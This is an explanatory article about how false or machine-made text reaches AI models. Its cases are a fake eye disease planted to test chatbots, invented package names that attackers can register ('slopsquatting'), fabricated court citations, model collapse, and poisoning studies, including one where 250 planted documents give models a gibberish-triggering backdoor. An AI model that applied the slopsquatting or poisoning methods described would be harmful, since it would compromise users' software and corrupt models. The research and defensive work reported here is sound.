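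### An editor's defense and the corrections

Publishers responded to the phrase in different ways. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024 for reasons that included nonstandard phrases, compromised peer review and irrelevant references. MDPI left its paper in place and issued a correction, which also removed irrelevant citations.

In February 2024, an Elsevier journal published a paper that claimed to have used vegetative electron microscopy to study cellulose fiber that bacteria had made from date syrup. The paper's senior author was also an editor at the journal. Elsevier at first defended the phrase. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the journal's editor-in-chief considered it short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and was content with it. Magazinov ridiculed the idea that bacterial cellulose is a vegetative structure. Elsevier had issued a correction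 by the time Snoswell and colleagues published their findings in April 2025.

The episode shows the risk of relying on experts to recognize nonsense. Even after somebody had flagged the phrase, an editor who knew the field found a meaning for it. Software does better once people know what to look for. The Problematic Paper Screener, which searches 130 million articles every week for suspicious wording, now checks for the phrase.

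No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on models newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. A current chatbot asked directly about the phrase will probably call it an error, because so many articles now explain it. But the original test measured whether a model would write the phrase when continuing an old text on bacterial spores, and a model that calls the phrase an error when asked might still do that.

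### A disease made up to be found

On April 7, 2026, Nature published a report by Chris Stokel-Walker on a second case, in which the falsehood was deliberate. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and a team of colleagues had invented bixonimania, an eye condition that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that medical students, and even people who worked in AI, often had little idea where language models got their information. The invented disease was meant to leave a trail that would show them.

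| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 16, 2024 | A blog post on Medium asks how many people have bixonimania |
| April 26, 2024 | Preprints.org posts the first fake study |
| By the end of April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| May 6, 2024 | Preprints.org posts the second fake study |
| November 27, 2024 | A medical journal publishes an article that cites the second study |
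| March 30, 2026 | The journal retracts the article |
| April 7, 2026 | Nature describes the hoax |
| April 10, 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second study |

The team made the hoax easy to spot for anyone who read the studies. "Mania" is a term from psychiatry, not eye medicine. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser", works at a university that does not exist. The first study, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reports a program that detects the disease with 92% accuracy and adds that this is impressive, "as this entire paper is made up". It thanks a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. One bibliography entry, which links to a Medium post, is followed by the words "Fictional Reference".

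The second study, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial with "fifty made-up individuals" and credits the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding. It also has mistakes that a specialist should notice. It gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometers, which is mostly green to red. It reports stronger effects in people with skin types Q and Z, but the Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use runs from I to VI.

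But the plainest admissions are in the body of each study. Neither abstract contains the words "made up" or "fictional", so a person or program that read only the abstract would have needed some medical knowledge to detect a problem. Preprints.org posts papers without peer review, but it screens them first. It received *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* on April 15 and approved it ten days later.

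### What the chatbots answered, and how they knew

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the answers that Nature collected from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fit.

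Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, and others to questions about discolored eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says that when a user mentioned only pink eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. If the user ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, the chatbots suggested other kinds of discoloration and eventually bixonimania.

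The timing suggests that the chatbots retrieved the word rather than learned it in training. It seems to have first appeared online in the middle of March, so the chatbots were repeating it within about six weeks. Developers needed far longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it. OpenAI's newest model that April, GPT-4 Turbo, had training data up to December 2023, before the blog post existed. The first study came out four days before the end of April, so some of the answers may have relied on blog posts alone.

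Some of these answers are better evidence than others. A chatbot with no information about a disease may still answer as if it were real when a user names it, and an answer about whether someone's symptoms fit could be based on the question alone. Copilot's remark is vague enough to apply to almost any unusual condition. Gemini's mention of blue light is stronger evidence if the user had not brought it up. The best evidence is from Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, which said that the disease affects one person in 90,000 (La Nación, 2026). The abstract of the first study gives the same figure, which a model would be unlikely to guess.

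Osmanovic Thunström describes the experiment mainly in terms of training. The plan relied on Common Crawl collecting the planted pages and developers then training models on them. That may well have happened later, but it cannot explain the answers from April 2024. The OECD's public database of AI incidents has an entry on the case, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*. The entry attributes the answers to the chatbots' training data and the way they generate responses, and does not mention web search. A label on the entry marks this explanation as AI-generated.

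### The article that cited it

Chatbots picked up both the fake studies and the blog posts, although Osmanovic Thunström had expected some kind of filter to keep the studies out and had thought the posts were too few to have any effect. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in Springer Nature's peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, even cited the second fake study. The paper examined 250 people with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India.

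They found that people with more severe dark circles spent more time at screens, on average 6.6 hours for severe cases and 3.1 for mild ones. Discussing this result, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". POM is periorbital melanosis, the medical term for dark circles. They added that research on the mechanism was under way and cited the second study. The sentence about bixonimania gave readers a ready explanation for the link with screens, though it had no bearing on the measurements.

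How the citation got there is unknown. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, suggests that some researchers use AI to find references and never read the papers. That could explain the citation, but someone could also have searched for blue light and dark circles and read only the abstract. The reference would have passed every check for invented references because the study existed and had a working DOI. It also supported the sentence that cited it. A reviewer would have had to open the study and read a few paragraphs to find the problem.

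According to Osmanovic Thunström, chatbots became more likely to treat bixonimania as real after the article mentioned it in a peer-reviewed journal. This is plausible, because a search could now return an apparently independent medical source as well as the team's own pages. But Osmanovic Thunström ran the experiment, and confirming this observation would require counting such answers from before and after November 2024.

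*Cureus* retracted the article after 16 months. The second study stayed online for nearly two years, until three days after *Nature*'s report. The notice that now replaces *Bixonimania* gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content", which the team had more or less acknowledged in the original. Preprints.org has also removed the first study. Copies of the three texts that people or programs downloaded earlier carry no such notices.

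### Why the answers improved

Chatbots could still suggest bixonimania in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American. After Nature's report, several chatbots began to say it was a hoax.

This did not require developers to change a model. A chatbot that looked up the word in 2025 would have found the blog posts, two studies and a journal article. By the middle of April 2026, it would have found a retraction, a withdrawal notice and many news stories about the fake disease. Search had brought the falsehood to chatbots within weeks and could bring the correction just as fast. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" cannot be corrected this way while it remains in a model's parameters, and it persisted through several generations of models.

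The improved answers may hide a remaining error, because models trained between 2024 and early 2026 could have learned about bixonimania from the fake studies before anybody had exposed them. An easy test would be to switch off search and ask about the disease in both Claude Fable 5, whose training data end before Nature's report, and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably include the news stories. If only the older model described the disease as real, it would be reasonable to suspect the fake studies. A model that had learned the whole first study might still answer correctly, because the team admitted in it that the disease was fictional. No such comparison appears to have been published.

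### Was it right to plant the disease?

Reuther asks whether the team should have left the studies online. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that they had consulted physicians, patients and others to make the experiment as harmless as they could. The interview also contains a warning that other people could use the same method with worse intentions.

The team chose the disease fairly carefully. Pink eyelids are a minor complaint, and chatbots suggested bixonimania only after more common conditions. A deliberate hoax is also easier to study than an accidental error. The team knew when each planted page went online and what it contained, whereas Snoswell and colleagues had to reconstruct the history of their phrase decades later.

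There was still some risk. In the first study, the team wrote that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light. Somebody with an eye infection who got this advice from a chatbot might have bought the glasses and waited. There seem to be no reports of harm, but anyone who waited would have had little reason to trace the delay to a fake study.

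The stronger objection is that the hoax lasted too long. By the end of April 2024, the team had shown that chatbots would repeat an invented disease. Testing whether models also learned it from their training data would have taken longer, which could justify keeping the studies up for a while. But that would also have required tests with web search off, and the answers reported so far do not show whether the chatbots drew on training data or search results. Meanwhile, anyone who searched for the false medical claim could still find it, and three researchers in India had a paper retracted. They should have read what they cited, but they had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

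The team could have kept most of the benefit by setting a date for revealing the hoax, or by posting a new version with the word "fictional" in the title and abstract as soon as a journal cited it. A random code hidden in a page's text is a better test than a false claim of whether a model has trained on that page, and it misleads nobody. Only a false claim can show whether a chatbot will repeat medical nonsense, but the team had that result within weeks.

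## Invented software packages and court cases

Checking that the bixonimania studies existed could not expose the hoax, because anyone who looked them up would have found them. Invented entries have also got into software registries and directories of court decisions, even though the same check should work much better there. A package is either in its registry or it isn't, and a legal citation normally gives the volume and page where the decision begins.

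### Package names that models make up

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A single command with the package's name installs it. Chatbots that write code often include this command, and sometimes the package they name does not exist.

At first this only wastes time, because the command fails. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a model for code, note the names it invents, and upload malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who follows the same suggestion installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

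In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some of the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages. The models recommended packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those recommendations were for packages that were not in the registry. The rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. Altogether, the models invented 205,474 different names.

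An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model produces it again. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The model repeated the name in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. An attacker could therefore find the names a model repeats reliably by rerunning prompts a few times.

Only 133 of the invented Python names (0.17%) matched a deleted package, although Spracklen and colleagues had expected many to do so. Another 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages that the model had recommended for the wrong language. Only 13.4% were within two characters of a real name, so most were not simple misspellings.

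### Newer models and the names they share

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The best model in the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.6%, so commercial models had hardly improved. The open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had caught up with them at 4.8%. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues also asked models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov took names only from the answers. Churilov also did not test coding agents that can look up a package before recommending it, and the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than all five.

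All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. More than half of the names differ from a real package's name by one character.

Even an exact lookup can give wrong results. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported 127 shared names, but 26 of the names behind that count came from correct code. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programmers install "beautifulsoup4" but import "bs4". Churilov had also used old package lists, which lacked some packages that existed by the time the models recommended them. He corrected both mistakes in the November 2026 version by checking the live registries.

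### When an invention becomes a real package

Of the 2,282 package names that Churilov's models invented in April 2026, 25 (about 1%) were in a registry by early November. One had hosted malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation, and a third contained no code. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some of their publishers may be researchers or people protecting the names.

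Publishing the names does not seem to have attracted many attackers. Churilov's list of 104 shared names was online by mistake for six months, and one of them was registered in that time, about the same rate as for the unpublished names. But the main comparison was too small to reliably detect a rise from 1% to anything below about 10.5%.

An invented package can spread further once someone publishes it. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a researcher published a package under an invented name. People downloaded it, and other packages came to depend on it. Programmers who installed those packages could get the invented one as well, without ever seeing a chatbot suggest it.

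### What registries and developers can do

Rejecting names that are not in the registry adds little protection, because installing them would fail anyway, and the check passes once an attacker has registered the name. Allowing only packages on a list of well-known ones would be safer, but someone has to keep the list up to date, and it would block good packages that few people use.

Registries can also block names from being registered. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some different spellings as the same name. When Churilov sent PyPI's security team the original list of shared names in April, the team replied that 41 of the more than 100 Python names on it could still be registered under these rules. On npm, four of the shared names were safe because they begin with a prefix that belongs to an existing organization.

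After an attack, npm quarantines some names by replacing the malicious package with a harmless placeholder. Churilov's models suggested 13 names with such placeholders, and ten more that had hosted malware on PyPI before the registry removed it. Quarantine is useful because models keep suggesting a name after the malware is gone, but it does not help anyone who had already installed the malicious package.

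Developers can instead try to make models invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues tested three methods on two small open models:

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% invented | 26.3% invented |
| Retrieving descriptions of real packages | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Having the model check its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training on valid names | 2.7% | 10.3% |
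| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Further training worked best, but it reduced the share of programming test problems DeepSeek solved from 51% to 25%. CodeLlama's score fell less, from 20% to 16%.

Comparing a package's creation date with the model's training cutoff might be an easier safeguard. If a model without web search recommends a package created after the cutoff, it has almost certainly made up the name. A coding tool could hold such packages for a person to review. This check would miss names that attackers had registered before the cutoff.

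### Invented cases in court

American lawyers support their arguments with precedents, earlier decisions that courts often have to follow. In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel of New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of such incidents. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The legal software company Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States.

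These are counts of decisions, and one decision may concern many false citations. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it misses false citations that nobody noticed or that the court did not mention. People without a lawyer account for about 60% of the American cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

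A few of the cases involve rulings by judges, partly because a judge may ask one side's lawyer to draft an order, or adopt a draft the lawyer has offered. If the judge signs it without checking the citations, any invented case in it becomes part of the court's decision.

### A divorce order based on two cases that did not exist

This seems to have happened in Georgia in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025). A husband obtained a divorce in July 2022 after notifying his wife only through a published notice. She had moved to Texas, and she later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer had cited both cases earlier and appears to have drafted the order.

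The wife appealed and pointed out that the cases were fictitious. The lawyer's reply did not address this. Of its 15 citations, seven were to invented cases and four were to real but irrelevant ones. One of the invented cases supported a request that the wife pay the husband's legal fees for the appeal.

The appeals court had no transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one it would normally presume that the trial court had followed the law. The two invented cases in the order were enough to overcome that presumption. On June 30, 2025, the Court of Appeals vacated the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. It suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the invented cases in the order.

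Vacating an order cancels its legal effect but does not erase its text. The appeals court did not say whether any legal database had stored the trial court's order, and many trial orders never enter one. The appeals court's opinion is on Lexis, one of the two main commercial databases of American law. The opinion's appendix lists invented cases, clearly marked as fictitious. In a copy that Lexis's editors had not yet reviewed, the invented citations appear to link to other documents, presumably the real cases at the same volume and page numbers.

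The same thing happened in a Georgia murder case. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence, had asked for a new trial. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports that the judge denied her request in an order that copied fabricated citations from a prosecutor's draft. The Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order in May 2026 and urged trial judges to keep in mind that such drafts may have been written with AI.

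### An opinion removed from the docket

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion he had issued on June 30, 2025, in a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The cases it cited were real, as far as is known, but the company's lawyers found that it gave the opposite outcome for three of them and attributed many quotations to decisions that did not contain them. In a letter quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), they added that the errors had come up in another lawsuit. Charlotin told The Washington Times (2025) that lawyers in that lawsuit had tried to cite the opinion as precedent, which means it was being used as a source within about three weeks of its release.

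Neals withdrew it the day after the letter. Neals (2025) later wrote to the federal courts' administrative office that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that the court had released an early draft by mistake. Drafts normally went through several reviews and a citation-checking tool, but this one did not.

The court removed the opinion from the public docket so nobody would rely on it, though the clerk's office keeps a copy. The corrected opinion of August 19, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc* (Neals, 2025), is in the government's public database. It reaches the same result and mentions the withdrawn draft in a footnote. Neals's letter does not discuss Westlaw or Lexis, so it is unclear whether they had stored the draft or what they did with it.

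A court order removed from a docket may not stay off it either. After a federal judge in Mississippi withdrew a faulty order that same summer, the state's attorney general attached a copy to a new filing, which put the order back on the public docket, The Washington Times reported.

### How an invented opinion entered Westlaw and Lexis

The clearest case of an invention entering a legal database came from the 2023 sanctions decision. Castel attached one of ChatGPT's fake opinions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to the decision with a do-not-cite watermark. Westlaw and Lexis both copied its full text along with the decision. According to UNC Law Library, they also turned the fake opinion's citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image.

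Lexis and Westlaw now put a warning above decisions that discuss suspected invented citations. They aim to leave those citations unlinked, but have occasionally linked an invented case to the real one with the same citation. In June 2026, Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, while Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases. The difference does not show how many warnings are missing, because the companies may not carry some of those decisions.

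Only one other court had cited "Varghese" by then, in a decision about the dangers of invented cases. That is encouraging, but "Varghese" is probably the most famous fake case in American law, so its record is weak evidence of how well a warning works for an obscure one.

### Checking citations and punishing lawyers

Checking that a case exists is more reliable than checking that a package exists, because a stranger cannot register a fake precedent. A lawyer who looks up an invented case in court records should find either nothing or a different case. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that nonprofits such as the Free Law Project offer free tools for this. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the cases they cite exist and that their citations are accurate. An existence check would have caught the two cases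 in the Georgia divorce order but not the CorMedix errors, which somebody had to find by reading the cited decisions.

Courts have also increased the penalties. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had cited invented material, according to the law firm Steptoe. The judge also barred two of them from the district's courts for two years. Charlotin's count has kept rising despite such sanctions, but far more people now use AI for legal work, so the sanctions may still have prevented some false citations. No comparison shows how many. The threat of suspension does not deter people who represent themselves.

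### Whether later models have learned the inventions

No invented package or court case described here is known to have reached a later model through training or retrieval, so this part of the loop is unproven. The 104 shared names do not prove it. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned some of them from the same tutorials and forum posts, where people often refer to a package by an informal name. The models could also have followed the same naming patterns independently, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations. Even a shared source would not show that a model invented the name.

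If a later model recommends an invented package after somebody has registered it, the model may just be repeating the original mistake. Better evidence that the registration influenced the model would be that it recommends the name much more often than earlier models did, or that it correctly describes functions that exist only in the registered package.

Invented court cases are most likely to reach later models through the decisions that expose them. A model given the whole *Shahid* opinion also receives the heading that labels the listed cases as fictitious. But search software often divides long documents into short passages, and a passage from the middle of that list might contain only names and citations in perfect legal form. Researchers could test this by giving a legal chatbot the opinion and asking about one of the cases.

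## What training on erroneous or machine-made text does to a model

Because outsiders can seldom trace a commercial model's mistakes to its training text, some researchers train their own models on text with known errors.

These experiments concern two effects that people often confuse. Model collapse is a general loss of variety and accuracy in models trained on the output of earlier models. The other effect is learning a particular falsehood, such as a wrong depth for Lake Ormsund. Either can occur without the other. A lot of accurate but repetitive chatbot text could make a later model's output less varied without teaching it anything false. A few hundred pages written by humans could teach it the wrong capital of France and leave its other answers almost unchanged.

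### Collapse in a bell curve

Even a model with only two parameters can collapse. Suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The researcher then discards the measurements, draws 100 random heights from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and keeps repeating this.

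The curve tends to get narrower. A sample's own mean lies in the middle of that sample, so the heights are on average slightly closer to it than to the true mean of the curve they came from. If the researcher adds up the squared distances from the sample mean and divides by the number of samples, *M*, the expected variance after each round is

(1 − 1/*M*) × the variance of the previous curve.

With 100 samples per round (*M* = 100), the expected variance falls by 1% each round. After 100 rounds, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. With a million samples per round, it would take a million rounds to shrink that far.

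A few runs that stay wide pull this average up, and a typical run would keep only about 13% of the variance. The center of the curve also drifts, because every sample mean is slightly off and the original heights are no longer there to correct it. On average, the squared drift equals the variance that the curve has lost. The final model therefore understates how much heights vary and is centered in the wrong place.

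Statisticians usually divide by *M* − 1 instead, which removes the bias. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that the curve still collapses. In any single run, its variance shrinks to zero with probability 1. The expected variance stays constant only because the curve becomes enormously wide in a tiny number of runs.

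Facts in a database are like the faces of a die, because a model either has a fact or doesn't. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of rolling a fair die ten times, never getting a 2, and reweighting the die to match those rolls. The chance of missing the 2 is about 16%, and the reweighted die can never produce one. Similarly, if a model writes *M* statements for its successor to learn from, and a certain fact makes up 1/*M* of its output, the chance that the fact is missing from those statements is about 37%. For a fact ten times as common, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text.

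### A language model that trained on its own output

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare items, from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original data. Limited samples are the main cause, but a model that is too simple for the data or a training procedure that misses the best fit can also contribute.

The researchers tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using a collection of Wikipedia text. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on the real text, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The model then read the collection in blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and wrote a continuation of each block. This produced an artificial collection of the same size, which the researchers used to train the next generation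 of the model.

Later generations predicted real text less well, but the decline was only minor when the team mixed in a random 10% of the original text each time. Given a test passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

Later models' output became less varied, as expected, because they wrote more of the text to which the first model gave a high probability. As the jackrabbits illustrate, they also introduced new errors by writing some text that the first model would never have produced.

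The experiment was small, and some of its design choices may have sped up the decline. The team generated text with a method that favors the most probable continuations, which should make rare material disappear faster than random sampling would. More importantly, the main version discarded all the original text after the first generation.

### Keeping the original text

Developers do not delete the internet each time they train a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained a series of small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection as large as the original, and the next model started from scratch with either the newest collection alone or everything so far. For the smallest model, with 9 million parameters,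 the prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better) changed as follows:

| Training text | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest collection only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Newest collection only, but larger each time | 1.82 | 2.18 | not tested |
| Original and all later collections | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |

Accumulated text is also longer, but the second row shows that length explained only part of the benefit. Larger models, with up to 126 million parameters, followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first data set rather than the value of human writing.

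Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out why the error stays bounded in a simpler case, linear regression, where a model predicts a number from several inputs. Let *E* be the error of the first model. If each new data set replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of fresh random noise, and the error after *n* rounds is *n* × *E*. If the data accumulate, it is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

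which never exceeds π²/6 × *E*, or about 1.64*E*. The reason is that the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training data at that point. Its noise can shift the model only 1/*i* as far, and squaring this gives 1/*i*².

| Data for each new model | Error after 10 rounds | Error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 10*E* | 100*E* |
| Newest output only, but more of it each round | 2.9*E* | 5.2*E* |
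| All batches, including the original | 1.55*E* | 1.63*E* |

The same thing happens to the bell curve if the researcher keeps all the earlier heights and adds 100 new ones each round. Round *i* then multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100*i*²), so the expected variance never falls below about 98% of the original, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the π²/6 result to other statistical models.

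Keeping the earlier data worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, the error still rose as data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The generated faces still varied in major ways but had mostly lost details such as glasses and accessories. So a model's average error can stay fairly low while it stops producing uncommon things, which make up many of the entries in a reference database.

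### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Some of the same researchers argued in *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) that the public alarm about model collapse was exaggerated. They read 28 papers and found eight definitions of the term. Under some definitions, any increase in average error qualifies as collapse, while under others the error must grow without limit. Others concern the loss of rare data or the appearance of fabricated data.

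These differences in definition can lead researchers to disagree about the same graph. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse. By the strictest definition, even the 1.64*E* in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' calculation would count as collapse.

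Schaeffer and colleagues think researchers should give the most weight to studies with realistic conditions, in which training sets grow, filtering improves, and machine-written text accumulates alongside human text. Under those conditions they expect no catastrophic rise in average error. They also calculate how long total collapse would take in a simple model in which each generation copies the frequencies in a random sample. The number of generations until only one outcome is left grows in proportion to the sample size times the entropy, a measure of the data's variety. With as much text as the public internet holds, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of collapse.

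That is reassuring about the risk of chatbots producing only text about jackrabbits, but less so about the loss of obscure facts. The calculation gives the time until only one outcome remains, and the result of Suresh and colleagues implies that a word that appears once will disappear long before then. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that models will lose some rare data, but consider it unclear how much and how quickly.

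*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about synthetic examples whose labels come from a rule that is wrong in the same way every time. If *p* is the synthetic share of the data and *c*² measures how wrong the rule is, the model's error stops falling at a level that grows at least in proportion to *p*²*c*². Halving the synthetic share can cut this minimum to a quarter, but adding more data in the same proportions does not lower it.

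The two mathematical results are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume fresh random noise in each round, and much of that noise averages out as the data accumulate, but a consistently wrong rule never averages out. Misannotations in protein databases are more like a consistently wrong rule, because annotation transfer puts the same wrong label on many similar proteins.

Work published in 2026 has not settled the definition of model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still defines it as declining performance and warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) attributes many of the catastrophic results to the unrealistic practice of replacing all the data. It identifies a greater risk for languages with little text, where generated content can easily outweigh genuine text, as happened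 in Greenlandic Wikipedia.

Sources agree more about the remedy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable if synthetic data fully replace real data, but reports that keeping even 1% real data changes this outcome. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends keeping human-written data in the training data. It adds that synthetic text from only a few sources makes a model more fragile than synthetic text from many.

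Developers have good reason to follow this advice, so widespread collapse among new models seems unlikely. But keeping the original text does not remove false statements from the text developers add, and a model can learn those statements without collapsing.

### How many false documents it takes

In the largest experiment on planted text, the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents, not on their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the text to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model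 size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

This does not mean that 250 web pages are enough to make a chatbot repeat any false claim. The models learned a response to a meaningless phrase, and presumably no other document contradicted that response, including the extra clean text given to the larger models. By contrast, a false claim about the capital of France would compete with a great many true ones.

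*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 documents, and only 0.32 with 500. Some of the 0.08 may reflect answers the model would have given without this training.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models typically need to train on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, before they treat a false claim as true. Less plausible claims require more. For plausible claims, far fewer documents could be used if they were repeated more often. For one implausible claim, however, the belief rate fell from 80% to 50% when the training used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000, with the total amount of training unchanged. An error that websites copy word for word may therefore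 affect a model less than one that many people have retold, at least if the error is implausible.

Much of the variation in results comes from how researchers test for belief. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals, using a thousand statements per fact. In a direct comparison between the true and the false capital, the models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. This test is much easier to pass than one that requires a model to bring up the claim unprompted or defend it in an open conversation.

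In medicine, ordinary tests may not detect the damage. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that models fine-tuned on false medical examples scored nearly the same as before on standard medical tests. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, apparently an earlier version of the same study, harmful recommendations became more common as the share of false examples rose. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed a model's parameters directly instead of its training text. A single false fact inserted this way also affected answers to related questions.

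### Competing true text

Training text often contains both the right answer to a question and wrong ones. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested what models do when the two are equally common. He trained small models from scratch on math problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The mistakes were random in some data sets and followed a single false rule in others.

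Krestnikov then compared the probability a model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all possible wrong ones. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50%. When the mistakes were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59%, while smaller ones did not favor the correct solution. When the mistakes followed a consistent false rule, no model favored the correct solution, and the largest gave it about 49%.

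There were exceptions. One consistent rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, did slightly worse than the truth. In larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, a learnable false pattern pushed the correct share below 50%, although the models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the false one from the training text.

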